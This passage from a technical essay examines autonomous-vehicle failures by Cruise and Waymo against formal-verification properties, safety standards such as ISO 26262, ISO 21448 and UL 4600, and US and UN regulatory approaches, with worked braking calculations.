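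No benchmark described so far contains such a property. `!blamable_crash` concerns overlap with a car in front, and like it, the closed-loop and CommonRoad studies consider nothing after a collision. Legal safety also doesn't cover the pedestrian's entry into the lane, because another driver caused it. Software could therefore satisfy every collision-avoidance property in these studies and still drag a pedestrian.

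Road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet that drove 10 million miles would have a 37% to 90% chance of having no such collision.

Cruise paid the firms that conducted the investigations. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed the company's response, has both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. These limitations matter more for the account of who knew what than for the sequence of movements. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

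### How slowly to pass a queue outside a school

In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near her school, leaving her with minor injuries. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles, according to NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. By the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

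If those figures are right, perception and braking both worked, and the open question is the speed beforehand. With the same braking over the same distance, a car stops completely from any speed up to

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}.$$

So a car travelling slightly slower might have stopped in time. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

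A worst-case rule would require a speed far below 15.9 mph. Suppose a child can emerge 1 m to the side of the car's path at 2 m/s and reach it in half a second. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car has 0.2 seconds to brake, so it can stop in time only if it is travelling at 1.6 m/s (3.6 mph) or less. Few people would accept that speed beside every row of parked cars, though it might be reasonable outside a school when children are arriving. Set-based methods for hidden road users can enforce either limit. Someone must first decide how much risk from hidden pedestrians is acceptable, because that decision determines which property to prove.

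### How close the benchmarks come

The table sets the reconstructed properties beside the nearest existing work.

| Failure | Property | Nearest work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | Stay stopped while the signals are active | Bosch and CARIAD planner | School buses, remote assistants |
| Hidden officer | Keep to the order until the officer releases the car | Traffic rules in temporal logic | Hand signals and hidden officers |
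| Utility pole | Never plan a path through a rigid object | CommonRoad collision check | Deciding which objects are rigid |
| Chain | Detect it before the last point at which braking helps | Reduced YOLO detector | Thin objects, distance |
| Flooded road | Stop before water that may be too deep | Verified fallback trajectories | Water as an obstacle |
| Cruise dragging | Stay stopped after contact until someone confirms it is safe | None | Everything after the impact |

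Only the chain property is mainly about a neural network's output. The others can be written using the planner's own variables, and existing model checkers could check them if the relevant code is ordinary code. Each still needs perception to supply a correct value for a variable such as "signals active" or "rigid".

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a program that departs from its design. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. For software units, the 2018 edition recommends formal verification at levels C and D, but less strongly than methods such as inspection. At A and B, it makes no recommendation for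 or against formal verification.

Most of the failures above involved no broken part. They fall under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise because the specification is incomplete or the technology isn't good enough. Developers have to test the known conditions that trigger such hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A proof can show that a known scenario is safe at every speed and distance in the model, but it doesn't help find unknown scenarios.

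ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to machine learning. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify the training and test data, argue that the component meets its requirements, and keep monitoring it in use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address but largely lets developers choose their methods.

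None of the four requires a formal proof of a neural network. A developer may submit one as evidence, but has to explain which claim it supports. For example, a developer might claim that its car never passes a school bus with active signals. Model checking could support the part of this claim that the planner keeps the car stopped whenever it receives "signals active". The developer would also need recorded encounters to measure how often perception supplies that value correctly, and audits to cover the remote assistants. If perception missed the signals once in 1,000 encounters, a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would pass about three buses a week, even with a valid proof about the planner.

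### Waymo's evidence and the regulators' part

Waymo published its approach to a safety case in 2023 as *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The company groups hazards by whether they come from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. Its evidence comes mainly from engineering analysis, simulation, closed-course tests, road driving and monitoring in service. The approach does not depend on a formal proof of a neural network.

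According to the recall filings, Waymo found the school bus fault when monitoring showed a rising rate of incidents. It validated a correction and installed it before filing the recall. The update began six weeks after the first known event. A proof that the planner keeps the vehicle stopped would have been most useful before that event, as a check on each release. Monitoring would still be needed to check the proof's assumptions, including that the remote assistants are accurate.

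US federal regulation relies heavily on this kind of correction after the fact. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. In November 2026, the agency was still asking whether a remedy from November 2025 had worked. States can act through permits, as California did against Cruise in 2023 and against Waymo's freeway service in 2026.

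The system of UN vehicle regulations instead requires an authority to approve a vehicle type before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It contains a rule that a verifier could almost use as it stands. When another car cuts in at a speed lower by $v_{\text{rel}}$, the automated car must avoid a collision, subject to some further conditions, if the time to collision in seconds exceeds

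$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35.$$

For a speed difference of 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The formula is equivalent to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². Approval is based on documents, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and physical tests, so the authority checks selected cut-ins and doesn't require a proof covering all of them. The UN's work on a broader regulation for automated driving systems also centres on a safety case and an audit of safety management.
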